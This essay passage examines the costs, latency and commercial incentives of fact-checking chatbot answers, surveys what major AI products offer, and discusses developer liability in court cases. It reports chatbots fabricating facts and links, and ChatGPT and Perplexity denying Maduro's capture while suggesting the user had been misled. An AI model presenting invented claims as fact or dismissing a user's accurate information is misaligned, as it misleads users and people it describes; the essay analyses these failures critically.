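| Method | Cost per comment | Time per comment | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper for each comment | $0.0217 | 6.27 seconds | 0.632 |
| PremiseCheck, with reasoning | $0.0111 | 5.11 seconds | 0.630 |
| PremiseCheck, without reasoning | $0.0053 | 2.82 seconds | 0.631 |
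| GPT-5.5 checks a whole review in one call, without reasoning | About $0.0017 | 0.17 seconds | 0.678 |

Without reasoning, PremiseCheck cost three-quarters less and took less than half the time, with almost no change in accuracy. But even with reasoning, its accuracy was not far above 0.5, the score for guessing. The task is hard because each error is something an expert reviewer had misread or overlooked. On papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, the version without reasoning scored about 0.02 to 0.03 below GPT-5.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

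The last row shows an even simpler saving, in which GPT-5.5 read the paper once and judged all the comments together. This cut the cost to 7.7% of the original. The formula above assumes that every claim needs its own evidence, but the claims in a contract summary, for example, all rest on the same document. A checker can read that document once, so each extra claim adds little work. This helps less with a biography, whose claims may each need a different page.

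The time needed for retrieval varies just as much. Forcha and colleagues' checker for spoken claims took a median of 1.86 seconds to give feedback, and retrieval accounted for less than 1% of that because the documents were stored on the same computer. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1 typically took 9 seconds per reference when it searched online databases. A general chatbot that has to search the web will probably take closer to 9 seconds.

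### Why checking conflicts with streaming

Streaming displays an answer while the model writes it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper about preventing privacy leaks, points out that streaming shows users parts of an answer before any system has monitored or refined them. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for developers, warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. A sentence such as "She won it in 1968" may be ambiguous to a fact-checker until the next sentence names the prize.

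Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second. The 800-token draft in the price example takes 16 seconds to write, but with streaming the user can start reading almost immediately. If the system waits for the full draft and then runs all 20 checks in parallel, the user might wait about 20 seconds to see any text. Even instant checks would leave 16 seconds of that wait, because the system would still hold back the draft until it was finished.

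The system could instead check each sentence as the model finishes it. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for unsafe content, gives formulas for the total time. In these formulas, N is the number of tokens in the answer, M is the number of sentences, v is the model's speed in tokens per second, and D is the time for one check.

- Check once, after the full draft: N/v + D
- Pause after every sentence until its check is finished: N/v + M × D
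- Write the next sentence during each check: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(M × v)) + D

In the last formula, N/(M × v) is the time to write one sentence. If a check takes less time than that, it finishes before the next sentence does, and only the final check adds delay. *SentGuard*'s average answer has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and its filter takes 36 milliseconds per check. The table compares this filter with a two-second source check, again assuming 50 tokens per second.

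| Method | Total time, 36-millisecond check | Total time, 2-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Check after the full draft | 3.2 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Pause after every sentence | 3.8 seconds | 35.2 seconds |
| Write during each check | 3.2 seconds | 32.2 seconds |

A fast filter hardly affects streaming, but a slow checker that handles one sentence at a time makes a three-second answer take over half a minute. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the same limit for safety filters, where text appears at roughly the filter's speed if the model writes faster than the filter works.

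A developer can avoid most of this delay by checking several sentences at the same time. Each sentence would then appear about two seconds after the model wrote it, the first after 2.2 seconds and the last after 5.2. The system makes the same number of calls but needs more computing capacity at once. When a sentence fails its check, the system may have to discard the sentences written after it, because they could depend on the error.

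Catching an error early can also save work. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) had one model check each new sentence and another rewrite those that failed. This reduced the tokens spent on corrections by about 40% on one set of questions and 32% on another, compared with rewriting the whole answer after a failed check. They also report that the method was about 1.95 times as fast, although they could not run the checker and the model writing the answer at the same time, which a real product would do.

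The same experiment shows that a developer can spend extra computing on a check and get a worse answer. When the models answered questions without documents, checking and rewriting raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 26.4 to 32.3, but lowered GPT-4o's from 35.7 to 32.3. The checker was a version of Mistral 7B, so it may have been too weak to judge the stronger model's answers.

### Checks that keep pace with the model

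Ordinary code is fast enough to check for some errors while the model is writing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) presents a program that finds each equation as it appears and tests whether the two sides are equal, usually by substituting numbers for the variables, while the model keeps writing. If the equation fails, the program deletes whatever follows it, adds a short note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue from there.

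Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, without another call to a model. On 2,700 mathematical problems, the method raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, while the models wrote only 6% to 7% more tokens. It discarded fewer than 16 tokens per answer on average, because it caught errors soon after the models made them.

The method works because an equation contains everything needed to test it. The method can't find errors in prose, and it passes a correct calculation based on a wrong assumption. No similar program could work out when Edith Marlow was born, but developers could run simple checks on figures and web addresses without giving up streaming.

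### Using a cheap checker first

In tiered checking, a cheap checker looks at every claim and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive checker. If a small model clears 16 of the 20 claims in the price example, GPT-6.2 Sol would judge the other four for $0.028. The price list includes only a half-price rate for OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. At double those prices, Luna would judge all 20 claims for $0.007. The verdicts would then cost $0.035 in total instead of $0.14, a saving of three-quarters.

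The saving on the whole answer is much smaller, because the small model needs the same 20 searches. The total falls from $0.349 to $0.244, or by 30%. Tiered checking therefore helps most when the evidence has already been retrieved.

Assuming that 80% of claims can be cleared may also be optimistic. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a small entailment model that cleared a claim only when the model was more than 99% confident that a passage supported it. A large language model judged the rest. In tests on general and scientific claims, the small model cleared about 40%. At that rate, the verdicts in the price example would cost $0.091, a saving of 35%.

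The two-stage method did not reduce overall accuracy. On 659 general claims from a collection called FEVER, it was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the large model alone. On 279 scientific claims, the figures were 86.2% and 85.9%, a difference of one claim.

Tiered checking gives up a second look at claims the small model has cleared. About 98.5% of the model's confident verdicts were right on FEVER but only 90.1% on the scientific claims, where it made about 11 mistakes among 111 cleared claims. All of these were claims that should not have been cleared, because the small model could only approve claims. The scientific result is a better guide to unfamiliar subjects, since the small model had been trained partly on FEVER.

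A poor first checker can make two-stage checking pointless. Song and colleagues used their decision model to score whole comments and sent the most suspicious 70% to GPT-5.5. This cost 74% as much as sending every comment, but AUROC fell from 0.632 to 0.591. The decision model had done no better than guessing on whole comments, although it worked well on the explicit statements in PremiseCheck. Developers should therefore test the first checker on its own before relying on it to clear anything.

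### Choosing a checker under a budget

The best small checker may change with the subject or difficulty of the questions. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, therefore let a system learn which checker to use as it works. In their tests, they gave it two small checkers and set their resource use at 10% and 20% of that of a more demanding checker, whose verdicts they treated as correct.

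For each answer, the system picks one small checker at random, favouring the one with the better record for the computing it uses. It combines that checker's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree. The system accepts the answer if the result is above an upper cutoff and rejects it if the result is below a lower cutoff. If the result is in between, the system runs the checker that needs more computing. It also runs that checker on a small random share of the answers it accepts or rejects using the cutoffs, because otherwise it would never detect that it had accepted a wrong one.

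The developer chooses what share of wrong answers the system may accept, which was 20% in the main test. When the expensive checker finds a wrong answer, the upper cutoff rises by 0.8 of a step if the system had accepted that answer and falls by 0.2 of a step if it had not. After an adjustment for how often the system uses the expensive checker, these movements balance when the system accepts one wrong answer in five. A similar rule for the lower cutoff limits how many right answers the system rejects.

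Across four sets of problems, the system cost between 26% and 37% as much as asking the expensive checker every time. The system compares five answers to each question, and these figures leave out the cost of generating the extra ones. Its error rates were also close to the permitted limit. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it accepted 19.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 19.9% of the right ones.

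A stricter limit would let fewer errors through but send more answers to the resource-intensive checker. The limit applies to the average over a long series of questions, so the system could stay within it while accepting far more errors on one subject. A developer of a medical product, for example, would need a separate limit for drug doses and enough questions about doses to enforce it.

### Checking only risky claims

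Skipping a claim saves both the search fee and the cost of the verdict. If the system checked only five of the 20 claims in the price example, retrieval and verdicts would cost $0.085 instead of $0.34. It could choose which claims to check by type, such as doses, dates and quotations, or by the model's confidence in each claim.

If the system skips a claim, any error in it reaches the user. Choosing which claims to check by the model's confidence would often skip falsehoods that the model learned in training. Choosing by type avoids that problem, but the program that sorts the claims makes mistakes too. Forcha and colleagues' filter passed 112 of 117 traffic claims on to the checker and correctly filtered out all 30 everyday sentences. Four of the five claims it missed were about police powers, a topic that its training examples barely covered, so a filter that performs well on average can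 still leave one subject poorly protected.

### Reusing earlier work

Caching, which stores input the system has already processed so that it can be reused, lowers the cost of checking several claims against one document. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol to reread stored input, compared with $2 for new input. If a checker tests 20 claims one at a time against the same 8,500-token document, reading it afresh each time would cost $0.34, while storing it for 30 minutes and rereading it would cost about $0.04. The checker still has the whole document for every claim, so caching doesn't reduce protection.

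Storing verdicts saves even more, because a claim that has already passed needs no new search or verdict. But a stored verdict can go out of date, as the old advice on flu vaccines and egg allergies did, so the system needs an expiry date for each kind of fact. It also has to recognise when two claims mean the same thing, and a wrong match could lead it to approve a false claim that resembles a true one.

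Stored verdicts would probably help least with obscure facts, where a fail-safe matters most because models are most likely to invent them. Hardly anyone asks about an obscure chemist, so the system will seldom have a verdict ready. Thousands of people may ask about Einstein's birthday, but models already get that right.

### Checking after the answer appears

A developer can keep streaming by showing the draft immediately and correcting it later. Amazon offers a similar choice for the content filters in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to its guide *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode holds back each piece of text until the filter has scanned it, which is more accurate but adds some delay. The other mode sends the text to the user while the scan is still running.

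Checking later can also be cheaper. OpenAI halves its token prices for work submitted in batches, which would reduce the cost of the 20 verdicts in the example to $0.07. But batch results can take hours, so this better suits a company reviewing its chatbot's past answers. A correction meant for the user should arrive within seconds, so it would cost the full price.

Before the correction appears, a user may copy a false quotation into an essay, act on a wrong dose, or close the page and miss the correction entirely. A voice assistant can't change a sentence it has already spoken, so it would have to interrupt with a correction.

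A time limit is a compromise between holding text back and showing it immediately. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets customers set a limit of 1 to 30 seconds for calls to Amazon's filters, with a default of 5 seconds. If the filter doesn't respond in time, the software rejects the request unless the customer has chosen to let it through unchecked. A fact-checker with a time limit could show claims it hadn't finished checking with a "not checked" notice, but the claims that take longest to search for would then be the least protected, and they are likely to include the obscure ones that most need checking.

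A system can check some sentences before showing them and others afterwards. A medical chatbot could stream its general explanation, hold back the sentence containing the dose until a check finishes, and correct minor historical details later. This would add a few seconds only to sentences where a mistake could cause serious harm before it was corrected, provided the system recognises them.

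## What companies have adopted and the commercial reasons

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search the web and link to what they find. But the help pages for these features don't describe any step that checks each factual claim before the user sees it. Several companies do offer tools that check a draft response, mainly to businesses that build their own products, and those businesses have to switch the tools on.

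The usual explanation for why companies limit fact-checking is commercial. Checks cost money and slow the answer, and users may prefer a chatbot that replies immediately and rarely admits doubt. This fits much of what companies do, but they also spend money on accuracy in some products and have technical reasons to be wary of checkers.

### Finding, citing and verifying

A chatbot can search for a relevant document and cite it, by attaching a link or a passage to the answer, without verifying any claims. Verifying a claim means testing whether the source supports it.

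For example, it could write that Edith Marlow, the invented chemist, won the Harding Medal and link to a page that lists Ruth Kerr as the winner. Someone still has to compare the sentence with the page, and in most consumer products that is the user.

### Web search in the main chatbots

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also choose Search from a menu. Free users and people who haven't signed in can use it within usage limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* adds that workspace settings can restrict the feature at companies and universities.

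OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This check is the entailment test, which users must do by hand after the answer appears.

Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* describes two versions of the Claude app. In one, users switch search on or off for each chat, and on business plans an account owner must first allow it for the whole organisation. The newer version has no switch, and Claude searches "when it helps". Searches count towards usage limits, so Anthropic advises people on the free plan to turn search off for conversations that don't need current information. Those users must then guess in advance which answers will need a source.

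Gemini on the web uses Google Search by default when it looks for live information, according to Tom's Guide's *This little-known Gemini trick is the secret to fact-checking*, while Android users may have to allow it in their settings. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that some answers have no links. Google describes the links that do appear as content related to parts of the answer, which is a weaker promise than saying they support each claim. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users that Gemini can "hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual" and asks them to double-check what it writes about people.

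### How a chatbot decides whether to search

Chatbots search the web for only some questions, because live search uses a lot of computing and adds delay. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that an automatic routing system uses signals from the prompt and its context to choose whether to run a search or another tool. AI companies don't disclose how their routing works, and the Tow Center thinks it probably changes all the time.

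According to Anthropic, a developer building a product on Claude includes the search tool in a request, and Claude judges whether a search would help it give a more accurate response. If so, Claude writes a query, reads the results, and may search again using what it has learned before it answers with citations. In the 2025 version, Anthropic required an administrator to enable the tool before developers could use it.

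This decision has the same weakness as a self-check, because the model has to detect gaps in its knowledge, and the question may give no sign of them. "Who won last night's match?" obviously needs a search, but "Who runs the chemistry department at Manchester?" seems answerable from memory, even though the model's answer may have gone out of date last year. Users who want to be sure Claude searches can ask it to in the prompt, but those who don't suspect a problem have little reason to.

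### The denial of Maduro's capture

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. It also attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation, as the AI critic Gary Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

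Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. A model learns nothing after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The cutoff was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used.

The Tow Center objected that if a training cutoff were the only cause, a chatbot would be wrong every time. On January 5 it put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when to search. CJR notes that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as able to choose when to search. The Tow Center argues that if a company sells real-time search as a way to keep answers current, failing to use it on a simple news question is "a product defect".

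The Tow Center's comparison relies on only one later answer, and conditions had changed by then. There was more news coverage, and OpenAI may have intervened. Marcus, who tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired's report, thought the company had already patched the problem. Either way, Wired's explanation is incomplete. The training cutoff explains why ChatGPT's memory was wrong, but not why it relied on its memory when reliable reports were already online. The Tow Center therefore explains the failure better, although whether "defect" should carry legal weight is a separate question.

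Perplexity's case is a rare example of how routing can save money. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the user's question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center says the system therefore used less computing power on it, so the answer may have come from old data. The user had no way to see or correct that decision. Perplexity told the user that its information dated from late 2025, but it also suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation.

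Comparing repeated answers would probably have missed ChatGPT's error, but a source check could have caught it by searching for "Has Maduro been captured?" after the model drafted its answer. But if the routing system that skipped the search also decided which drafts to check, it might skip the check for the same reason. The developer would do better to base that decision on the draft, where a statement about who currently holds office is an obvious thing to check.

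### Gemini's double-check button

Google once offered consumers something much closer to a fail-safe, a double-check button it added in September 2023 to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. After reading an answer, users could click the button to have the system compare the answer's statements with Google Search results and highlight them in colour.

Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* tested Google's fact-checking button on an answer about the band Radiohead. The button highlighted several sentences in green, meaning that Search had found support for them. It marked as doubtful a sentence crediting the band with six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards. Radiohead has never won a Brit Award, so the warning was useful, but a user who didn't click the button would have seen the false sentence without the warning.

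The colours were also less precise than they looked. According to Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, an older help page, green meant that Search had found content "likely similar" to the statement. The page about Kerr's medal might well count as similar to the claim that Marlow won it. Orange meant either that Search results seemed to contradict the statement or that Search had found nothing relevant, which are very different reasons for doubt. The feature skipped tables and code, and the link it gave wasn't necessarily the source Gemini had used.

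Platformer asked Google why it didn't run the check before showing the answer. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product at the company, replied that people use the chatbot in many ways and that double-checking is often unnecessary. A poem, for example, doesn't need fact-checking. But that is a weak reason to leave the check off when someone asks for the history of a band.

Google could already tell factual questions from other requests well enough to use the distinction in a product. It announced in *How we've created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens*, also from 2023, that it would run the check automatically the first time a teenager asked a factual question. Google's reason was that many people, including teenagers, don't know that chatbots can hallucinate. Such people, whatever their age, would have been unlikely to click the button themselves.

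*Product Review*, an older Common Sense Media assessment of Gemini for teenagers, found that the automatic version of the check often cited marginal or incorrect material. Google therefore had some reason not to extend it to every answer.

Google now seems to have withdrawn Gemini's double-check button. The current help page on related sources no longer explains how to double-check an answer, and Google's help index lists no other page on this. A version of the index in British spelling still lists a page about it, but that version is probably out of date, because it also lists Gemini Agent where the other has the newer Gemini Spark. Google's Gemini *Release Notes* from September 2025 to July 2026 don't announce or explain a removal. Google may have found that few people clicked the button, or that its results were too poor to keep.

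### Slower modes for difficult questions

The same release notes show how Google separates fast answers from slow ones. In December 2025, Google switched the app's default model to Gemini 3 Flash, which it promoted for "lightning speed". Users could choose "Thinking" for harder problems. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra could also use Deep Think, which explores several hypotheses over repeated rounds of reasoning and generally takes a few minutes. The cheapest Ultra plan has cost $100 a month since May 2026.

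Google offers Deep Think mainly for mathematics, science and logic, where more reasoning can correct an error, and a separate mode, Deep Research, for long reports based on many searches. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer research modes. These modes find and cite far more sources than an ordinary answer does, but they don't necessarily verify more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented web addresses at the highest rate of the ten systems that Rao and colleagues tested.

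Some people will wait minutes for a better answer from a research mode, but they chose a slow mode for a task they consider difficult. Their patience doesn't show how users would react to a delay on every factual question.

### Tools for business customers

Developers who build products on other companies' models have more ways to check an answer. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that links statements in Claude's answer to passages in documents the developer supplies. The developer has to enable it for each request. The software splits the documents into sentences, Claude marks the ones it relies on, and a program turns these marks into exact quotations with their locations.

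In an earlier version of its *Citations* guide, Anthropic promised that citations would contain "valid pointers" to the documents. The program copies each quotation from the document, so Claude can't invent one. But Claude still chooses the passage, and the guide doesn't describe a separate test of whether the passage supports the statement. In the current guide, Anthropic also tells developers who extract data to confirm that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither.

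Citations add little cost because Anthropic charges for a few more input tokens but not for the quoted text in the output. Thomson Reuters, which uses Claude in its legal product CoCounsel, told Anthropic that the product "needs to cite its work" for lawyers to trust it. The company had first built its own citation system but found it hard to maintain.

NVIDIA offers a real check of the draft. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* explains two methods in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for controlling what chatbots send to users. The first is a source check:

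1. The developer's system retrieves passages relevant to the question, and the chatbot drafts an answer.
2. A language model receives the passages and the draft and must reply yes or no to whether the passages entail the answer.
3. The software converts the reply into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, the chatbot refuses to answer.

The second method, a variation on SelfCheckGPT, is for questions without supporting documents. It generates two more answers by default and uses a language model to check whether the original is consistent with them. The developer can replace a suspicious answer with a reply that the chatbot doesn't know, or send it with a warning that it may be inaccurate.

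Each method runs only if the developer has installed it and set a marker before the message that needs checking. NVIDIA says this lets developers check important answers and skip small talk. In the examples, each method gives one verdict on the whole answer, even if it is a long biography with one wrong date. If the checking model in the first method runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict, the software blocks the answer.

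Amazon sells a similar service through Bedrock Guardrails, which lets customers choose whether to hold back streamed text while it is being scanned. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports Amazon's claim that the service can filter out more than 75% of hallucinated responses. That figure is hard to use without knowing what share of correct responses the service also blocks. Microsoft introduced a comparable test called groundedness detection in 2024, and Google Cloud has offered a service that scores how well supplied texts support an answer.

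The table compares the main features.

| Feature | Use of sources | When it acts | Who turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Finds and cites | Before or during writing | The system or the user, if settings allow |
| Gemini's double-check, apparently withdrawn | Compares statements with search results | After display | The user, with an automatic first check for teenagers |
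| Research modes | Find and cite, with many searches | Before the report appears | The user |
| Anthropic's citations | Cites supplied documents | During writing | The developer |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Filters hallucinated responses | Before display or during streaming | The business customer |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Verifies against documents or repeated answers | Before the answer is sent, or as an added warning | The developer |

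Based on what companies have published, businesses can buy or install a checker, while people using ordinary chatbots get help finding sources but have to verify the claims themselves. Companies may run other checks that they don't disclose.

### The argument that users would leave

In a September 2025 article in *The Conversation*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield responded to OpenAI's paper on hallucinations. Xing accepts that developers could reduce fabrication by having models estimate their uncertainty and abstain when it is high, but gives two commercial reasons why a consumer chatbot would not do this.

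The first reason is cost. A system that estimates its uncertainty has to consider several possible answers, which takes more computing, and a popular chatbot would do this for millions of questions a day. Xing thinks the expense is worthwhile in fields such as chip design, where an error can cost millions of dollars, but not for consumers who expect instant, cheap answers.

The second is that users would leave. Xing expects that people used to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. As evidence, Xing cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that showed confident ones.

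Cost is a fairly strong argument against methods that compare repeated answers, but not against probes, which add only milliseconds. The main problem with probes is false alarms, which is a technical objection rather than an economic one.

The prediction about users is mostly conjecture. The air-quality project provides a real observation, but people look at a pollution display for a single reading, while a chatbot's answer may contain 20 claims, only one of them doubtful. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because Kalai and colleagues' theorem can't show what share of everyday questions are about rare facts.

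Xing also treats abstention as refusing to answer the whole question. Yona and colleagues prefer expressing doubt about a single claim. Users might tolerate that much more readily, but nobody has shown that they would.

### What companies' choices reveal about speed

The evidence on speed is more direct, though it still consists of design choices rather than usage figures. In January 2026, Google added an "Answer now" button to Gemini for people who don't want to wait while a model reasons. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026), Google vice-president Josh Woodward announced that tapping it would "stop Gemini App from thinking and answer right away", using the faster 3 Flash model. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* reports instead that the button doesn't switch models.

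Google presumably built the button because some people found the wait annoying. It didn't disclose in the announcement how many of them use it, or whether anyone stopped using Gemini because of the delay. Google's choice of a fast default model similarly suggests that it thinks most users want speed for most tasks. But a fast model is also cheaper to run, so Google would have a reason to choose one even if users were patient.

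Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2 and a fellow at Harvard Business School, gave Axios a commercial explanation: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." He argued that chatbot makers could show how confident a model is in an answer but have no real incentive to do so. Sanders knows the software market but doesn't work for a chatbot maker, so his is an informed outside opinion. Krawczyk's comment comes from inside Google, but it concerns whether checks are needed, not what they cost.

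By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining to answer. Companies may have feared that refusals drove users away, which would support Xing, but the chatbots had also gained web search, and NewsGuard's figures don't separate the two causes.

Commercially, the differences users can notice probably matter more than what they would prefer if they knew everything. Users will notice a 20-second delay, but they may never find out that a birth year they read was false. If they can't tell which chatbot fabricates less, a company will struggle to win them over with a slower, more accurate product.

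### Pressure from benchmark rankings

Benchmark rankings partly solve this problem by letting a company show that its model is better. Axios describes AI companies as competing fiercely to top them. But ranking models by accuracy alone discourages caution, so Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise errors.

Companies don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, and then publicly cited the comparison to argue that accuracy alone is a poor measure.

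Pressure to score well on benchmarks is a good explanation for why models learn to guess, but it doesn't explain well why chatbots show those guesses to users unchecked. Benchmarks usually test the model, while a check can be part of the product around it. A company could submit its model without a check, keep its high score, and still add the check to its chatbot.

### Where companies do pay for accuracy

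OpenAI lets people use search for free without signing in, which suggests that cost and speed don't always come first. Anthropic charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches when it introduced web search to its API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research*. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but millions of free searches still cost money. Searching once per question is much cheaper than searching once per claim, so free search doesn't show that companies would also pay for a full source check.

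Competition can push companies towards accuracy. When Claude first gained web search, only paying users in the United States could use it. McKay, in *Anthropic Finally Adds Search Capabilities to Its AI Assistant*, described the addition as removing "a key competitive disadvantage". Once rivals had search, users could easily see that Claude lacked it. A checker that silently removed errors would be harder to advertise, although a company could publish its error rates with and without the checker.

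Companies advertise reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, and LexisNexis once promised legal citations that were completely free of hallucinations. Companies presumably make these claims because customers care about accuracy. But such claims can attract customers even if they are false, as Magesh and colleagues' test of the LexisNexis tool suggests.

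OpenAI also accepts a "significant compute cost" to monitor GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misbehaviour, so it will pay for an extra check when it considers the risk serious enough.

A narrower version of Xing's argument fits the market for business tools, since Xing already accepts that expensive errors justify expensive checks. A law firm can lose a case or a client over an invented citation, so Thomson Reuters has a strong reason to pay for better citations. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a film's release date loses very little if the answer is wrong and pays nothing for accuracy. The commercial obstacle to fact-checking is therefore weaker where customers pay for reliability and can tell when they aren't getting it.

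Consumers also ask free chatbots about drug doses. A wrong answer may seriously harm the user, while the company loses little unless the error becomes public. Commercial incentives alone would therefore lead a company to check those answers less than the risk to users warrants.

### Technical doubts and falling error rates

Companies could also have held back because checkers aren't good enough, and the evidence for this is strong. Obeso and colleagues decided that their probe was not ready to control when a real product declines to answer, and many reference checkers flag genuine papers. Automatically checking every answer would show these mistakes to a huge number of people. Google's experience with double-check suggests that even a company with its own search engine had trouble finding the right evidence.

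Companies sell checkers to businesses but don't run them for everyone, partly because of who pays and partly because of doubts about the technology. A bank's chatbot can compare its answers with a small set of approved documents. This is much easier than what a general chatbot has to do, which is find evidence on the open web for any subject a user might raise.

Another possible reason is that models have improved, so each error costs more to catch and each warning is less reliable. A company might reasonably spend its money on training a better model instead. But in their current help pages, developers still warn users about model errors, so they evidently don't consider the problem solved.

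These explanations can all be true at once, and each is a reason not to run a full source check on every claim. A company could reject such a check and still care about the truth.

The cost of checking and the difficulty of judging evidence are much less convincing reasons to skip the simplest checks, such as testing links, which Rao and colleagues showed to be effective. Yet Anthropic still lists among the limitations of Claude's search that "website links may not function" on occasion. Some of those links may have worked when Claude cited them, and companies may already filter out others without announcing it. But when a chatbot still shows a link that was dead from the start, it is probably because nobody has made fixing the problem a priority.

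## Whether the duty to check should fall on developers

A fabricated answer can harm the person who reads it or the person it describes. Developers, businesses that put chatbots on their websites, and users can all help prevent that harm, and the law already gives each of them some responsibility. But none of the main European or American rules requires a developer to check every factual answer before a user sees it.

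### The case for a developer's duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many fabrications, that is the developer. In the earlier price example, searching for evidence on one claim and judging it cost about 1.7 cents. A user who values their time at $15 an hour and takes one minute to check the same claim spends 25 cents' worth of time, and every other user who receives the claim has to repeat the check.

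The Munich Regional Court used similar reasoning in LG München I (2026), a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. German courts don't expect a search engine to vet every page it links to, because it has no contact with the people who wrote them. But the Munich court held that Google could check its own summary, at least with a source check, which compares the summary with the pages it was based on.

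Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The summary made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

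The best argument for a developer's duty is probably that a chatbot can harm people who never chose to take the risk. The publishers, for example, had not asked Google anything. A warning on a chatbot reaches only its users, so someone it falsely accuses of a crime has to hope that strangers will read the warning and act on it.

The cost argument for making developers check is weaker when the user has better evidence than the developer. A company's staff can check a statement about their own contract at lower cost than a chatbot can if it has never received the contract.

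### Objections and replies

A developer often doesn't know how someone will use an answer, which was Krawczyk's objection at Google. A novelist may want an invented chemist, while a student needs facts about a real one. But a system that can recognise factual questions, as Google's check for teenagers did, can exempt fiction and brainstorming and still check a drug dose.

A stronger version of this objection is that only the user knows what is at stake. A film's release date is trivia to most people, but it could decide a copyright case, so it seems fair to expect a lawyer to check the date even if the developer doesn't.

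Mandatory checks could also favour large companies. Google has its own search engine, while a start-up has to buy searches. Law professor Eric Goldman makes a related argument in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), that OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which courts judge it, while smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. One reply is to begin with the cheapest checks, such as testing links, which even a small company can afford. Exempting small companies altogether would be harder to defend, because a wrong drug dose is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up's model.

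Users might also stop checking for themselves, as they might with a "verified" label. That would matter more if most users checked now, but in Liao and Sundar's experiment, fewer than half of the people who were offered an optional check used it.

The most serious objection to a strict duty is that it could make language models impossible to offer. A Georgia court took this view in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where the radio host Mark Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The court replied that under this rule even the most careful developer could not operate a language model without being liable for every mistake.

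Google made a similar argument in Munich about AI in search, but the court found that the company had offered nothing to support it. The two courts considered different remedies. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. The publishers wanted an order to stop Google repeating specific statements, and German law doesn't require fault for that. A duty to take reasonable care would avoid the Georgia court's objection, because a developer could meet it even if its model still made some mistakes.

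### When a business uses a chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal in February 2024, concerned the business that used a chatbot, regardless of who built it. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of the site.

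Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", which it took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

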